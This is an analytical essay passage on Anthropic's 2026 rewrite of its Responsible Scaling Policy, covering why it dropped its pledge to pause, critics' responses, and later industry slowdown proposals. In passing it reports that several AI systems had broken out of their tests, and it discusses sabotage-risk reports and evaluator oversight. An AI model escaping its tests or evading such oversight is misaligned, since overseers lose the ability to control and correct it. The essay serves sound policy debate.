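In 2023 he had expected this to happen if transformative AI came very soon, but he supported the ambitious requirements anyway. He assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't. He also thought that some things that looked impossible might turn out to be feasible. If they didn't, and no regulation had arrived, he thought people would "eventually 'figure something out'".

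Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights to show how hard the problem was. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends security roughly at SL4, the level below. RAND's judgement of SL5 doesn't show that the standard Anthropic recommends is impossible, so the case for dropping the pledge relies more on Karnofsky's two-year forecast.

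Oliver Habryka, one of the policy's sharpest critics, had earlier reached a similar conclusion to the main author of its replacement, that protections would lag. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, they dismissed this and said the company was on track.

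### A reason not to find danger

Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. That could have done the company extreme damage, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from it. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

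Anthropic had a lot of room for judgement in deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling out that threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed argument about the risks of misalignment. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised when it released an earlier model. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, but it was much less demanding than a pause.

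Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the obligation to pause. Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop, so it has less reason to deny the danger, but the admission also achieves less. Anthropic could instead have let an independent body decide when a model had reached a threshold, which would have allowed it to keep its promise without judging its own models. Karnofsky thought outside review was still too experimental to rely on. Few organisations have the expertise to do it, and many people in AI safety have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff.

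He also thought the higher requirements had stopped motivating people. Under ASL-3, the goal of resisting jailbreaks had been difficult but achievable, and it had united many parts of the company that would otherwise have had different priorities. The next level felt so remote that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away. He compared this to a race, in which a runner trying for a personal record is likely to do better than one trying for a world record.

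This explains why a company might want more realistic goals for its daily work, but it's a weaker reason to give up the pause. The pause requirement existed for cases where a company could not have its protections ready in time. If it applied only to protections the company could finish on schedule, the company would hardly ever need to stop.

### Unable to show that risk is low or high

Anthropic originally planned to use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen its protections and to provide evidence that could persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that the thresholds worked much better for the first purpose than for the second.

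When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that they would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

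Karnofsky called this gap the "grey zone" and expected Anthropic to be in it for a long time. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company stops whenever it can't show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent, while a government acts only when the chance looks higher than 20 percent. If both accept a best estimate of 5 percent, the company stops alone, because the risk is too low for the government to act.

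A cautious policy makes this worse, because the earlier a company pauses, the weaker its evidence will be for convincing others. If it waits for better evidence, it may pause too late to prevent much of the harm.

Karnofsky therefore thought ARC Evals' competitor exception, which required an admission of immediate danger, had rested on a mistake. He now thought no single point was both early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risk and late enough for such a warning to have a realistic chance of working. He thought the 2023 text had overestimated the tests and the political willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He would still have included an exception, but in less dramatic language.

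### Would a pause by one company help?

Karnofsky believed some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic argued similarly in version 3.0 that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

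He also doubted that a pause would serve as a warning. In the political climate of February 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thought a company in the lead could more credibly propose a general slowdown.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, took the opposite view of the signal in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have spurred governments and companies to solve the problem together. They did not think a report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies continuing would have the same effect. They were less worried than some people about losing this signal, because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

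Nobody could test these predictions in February. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delays in November. That is some evidence that a company can announce a delay without investors punishing it. But by then the danger was easier to see, because several AI systems had broken out of their tests, and the planned delay to training was short. Karnofsky had allowed for such changes. He thought pausing alone could become a good idea in some circumstances and had a private document describing them, but he wasn't confident he could turn them into a sound commitment.

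Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is unlikely to have been the main cause of the rewrite, although some reports connected the two. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the change as following a Pentagon pressure campaign. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that many staff had been able to read a near-final version for at least three months.

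### Was a voluntary pause ever the goal?

Looking back, Karnofsky listed three goals for RSPs: pushing companies to work urgently on protections, letting them try out practices that governments could later require, and building agreement about the risks. He described a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". He allowed that a small group of companies far ahead of the rest might slow down because of their policies, but said this had never been a major part of his hopes.

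Critics replied by quoting him. In October 2023 he had been excited that RSPs might produce a broad consensus around conditional pausing. His 2024 primer defined an if-then commitment as including a promise to delay AI development if necessary, and the definition didn't mention competitors.

Karnofsky answered that he had always expected this consensus to work through regulation. If he had been hoping for voluntary pauses, he said, he would have written that RSPs made them more likely. The primer also suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models.

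The texts mostly support his account of his own hopes. His 2023 post connected consensus to regulation, and both it and the primer treated voluntary commitments as a step towards something stronger. But he was also inviting companies to promise delays, and a reader could reasonably expect them to keep those promises. A pause could be part of the promise even if it wasn't the goal.

The difference matters for the hopes people had in 2023 because Christiano's tenfold estimate and Hubinger's scenario both relied on governments. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said that people should put less faith in RSPs. He had always thought RSPs needed to become regulation, and he now considered that extremely unlikely.

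### Did Anthropic break a promise?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. In one exchange from 2023, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read it.

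Hubinger later defended this reply, saying he had meant that the text stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a company that can change a condition whenever it likes has not committed itself to pausing. He exempted Karnofsky from this criticism, saying Karnofsky had been clear and consistent.

Anthropic's policy always allowed revisions and included an exception for emergencies or reckless competitors, but the company did little to correct people who took the commitment in its summary literally. Thomas thought the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

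Whether Anthropic broke a promise is a separate question from whether it was right to change the policy. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. thezvi agreed that it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the promise quietly later. His main worry was that Anthropic had made it harder for companies and governments to believe one another's promises, which they would have to do if they ever needed to agree on a pause.

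Karnofsky had also argued that governments find it easier to require things that companies already do. thezvi pointed out that this is a reason for companies to make commitments, since a government is less likely to require a pause that even the most safety-minded company has refused to promise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said that in every case he could recall, a company that promised to do something safe and expensive later backed out when the time came. OpenAI's halt over Astra is at least a partial counterexample, although it lasted only weeks.

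Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they had started. They considered whether Anthropic should keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because using the exception would give the company a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections and that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to continue in such a structured way.

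They mostly criticized what replaced the promise. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for highly capable models whose reports have significant omissions. The company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Williams and Freund also thought that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

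Chris Painter, a director at METR, also had a mixed response. He liked the new reports and roadmaps, but told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to "shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. METR had originally promoted RSPs as a way to create such moments.

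### What had changed since 2023

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause while becoming more certain that it would need to pause. This looks contradictory if the commitment depended on a forecast about whether protections would be ready in time. In 2023, Karnofsky warned that in one possible future, protections would come too late. In 2026, he gave the same warning about thresholds that Anthropic's leaders thought the company might cross within two years.

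The decision makes more sense if the failed assumption was that one company's pause would reduce the danger. In the earlier model, a long pause is a bad choice if it prevents little of the harm, so a company can drop its promise because it has become more confident that the lag will be long. The 2023 advocates had hoped that governments would take over before the competitor exception mattered, but by 2026 they had seen too little progress to keep relying on that.

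But this reasoning doesn't justify every part of the change. Anthropic kept a duty to delay if it has a clear lead, so it accepts that its own pause can sometimes be useful. It could have applied this duty at lower levels of capability, where protections could catch up more easily and a pause would probably be shorter. It could also have promised a pause of a fixed length, long enough to warn others but too short for competitors to overtake it. Karnofsky objects that firm commitments are hard to get right in advance, but although that is a good reason to keep them modest, it is a weaker reason to have so few.

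### Making everyone wait

Version 3.0 contained the beginnings of a new conditional proposal. Anthropic recommended that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Karnofsky compared this to American drug approval, where a company chooses how to make its case but can't approve its own product. If governments enforced the proposal, a developer without adequate protections would have to wait, and so would its competitors.

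OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases and Altman and Brockman's later call for common standards both place the burden of proof on the developer from the start.

Amodei proposed a broader slowdown. As he summarised it in November, his September plan had three steps:

- Companies would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry would work together to control the pace of AI development.
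- The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. This could relieve some of the pressure Karnofsky described, because people inside the company with no stake in its success could see whether its judgements about dangerous capabilities were honest. It does less to solve the problem of weak evidence, because even an evaluator with full access may be unable to show whether a risk is low or high.

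In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. According to Scripps News, he wanted the risk assessments to include models that companies use only internally. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This gives staff time to examine the model, but it is not a conditional pause because the wait can end before they have solved any problems they find.

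The proposals make different assumptions about protections.

| Proposal | What would hold development back | What it assumes about protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, February 2026 | A developer cannot make a strong argument that its systems are safe | Nobody can list all the necessary protections yet, but competent reviewers will recognise a good argument |
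| OpenAI's safety cases, September 2026 | A developer cannot justify continuing a major training run | Evidence gathered before and during training can show whether protections are sufficient |
| Amodei's plan, September and November 2026 | Companies and governments set a slower pace | Protections are behind, but can catch up if they have more time |
| Altman and Brockman's common standards, late 2026 | A developer cannot show sufficient safeguards for the next threshold | Developers can improve protections in steps, and people can measure capabilities well enough to place the steps |

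Amodei's plan requires the most optimism about protections, because it helps only if a moderate slowdown gives researchers enough time. thezvi says Amodei believes that careful execution and some caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If alignment needs decades of research, a slower pace would only delay the danger. The proposals that require a safety argument would handle this case better, because developers would have to keep waiting, but they would be much harder to enforce for that long, especially if some countries refused to take part.

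Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed framework by mid-January 2027, the month it hopes to start pre-training its next model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the company's October roadmap, policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.
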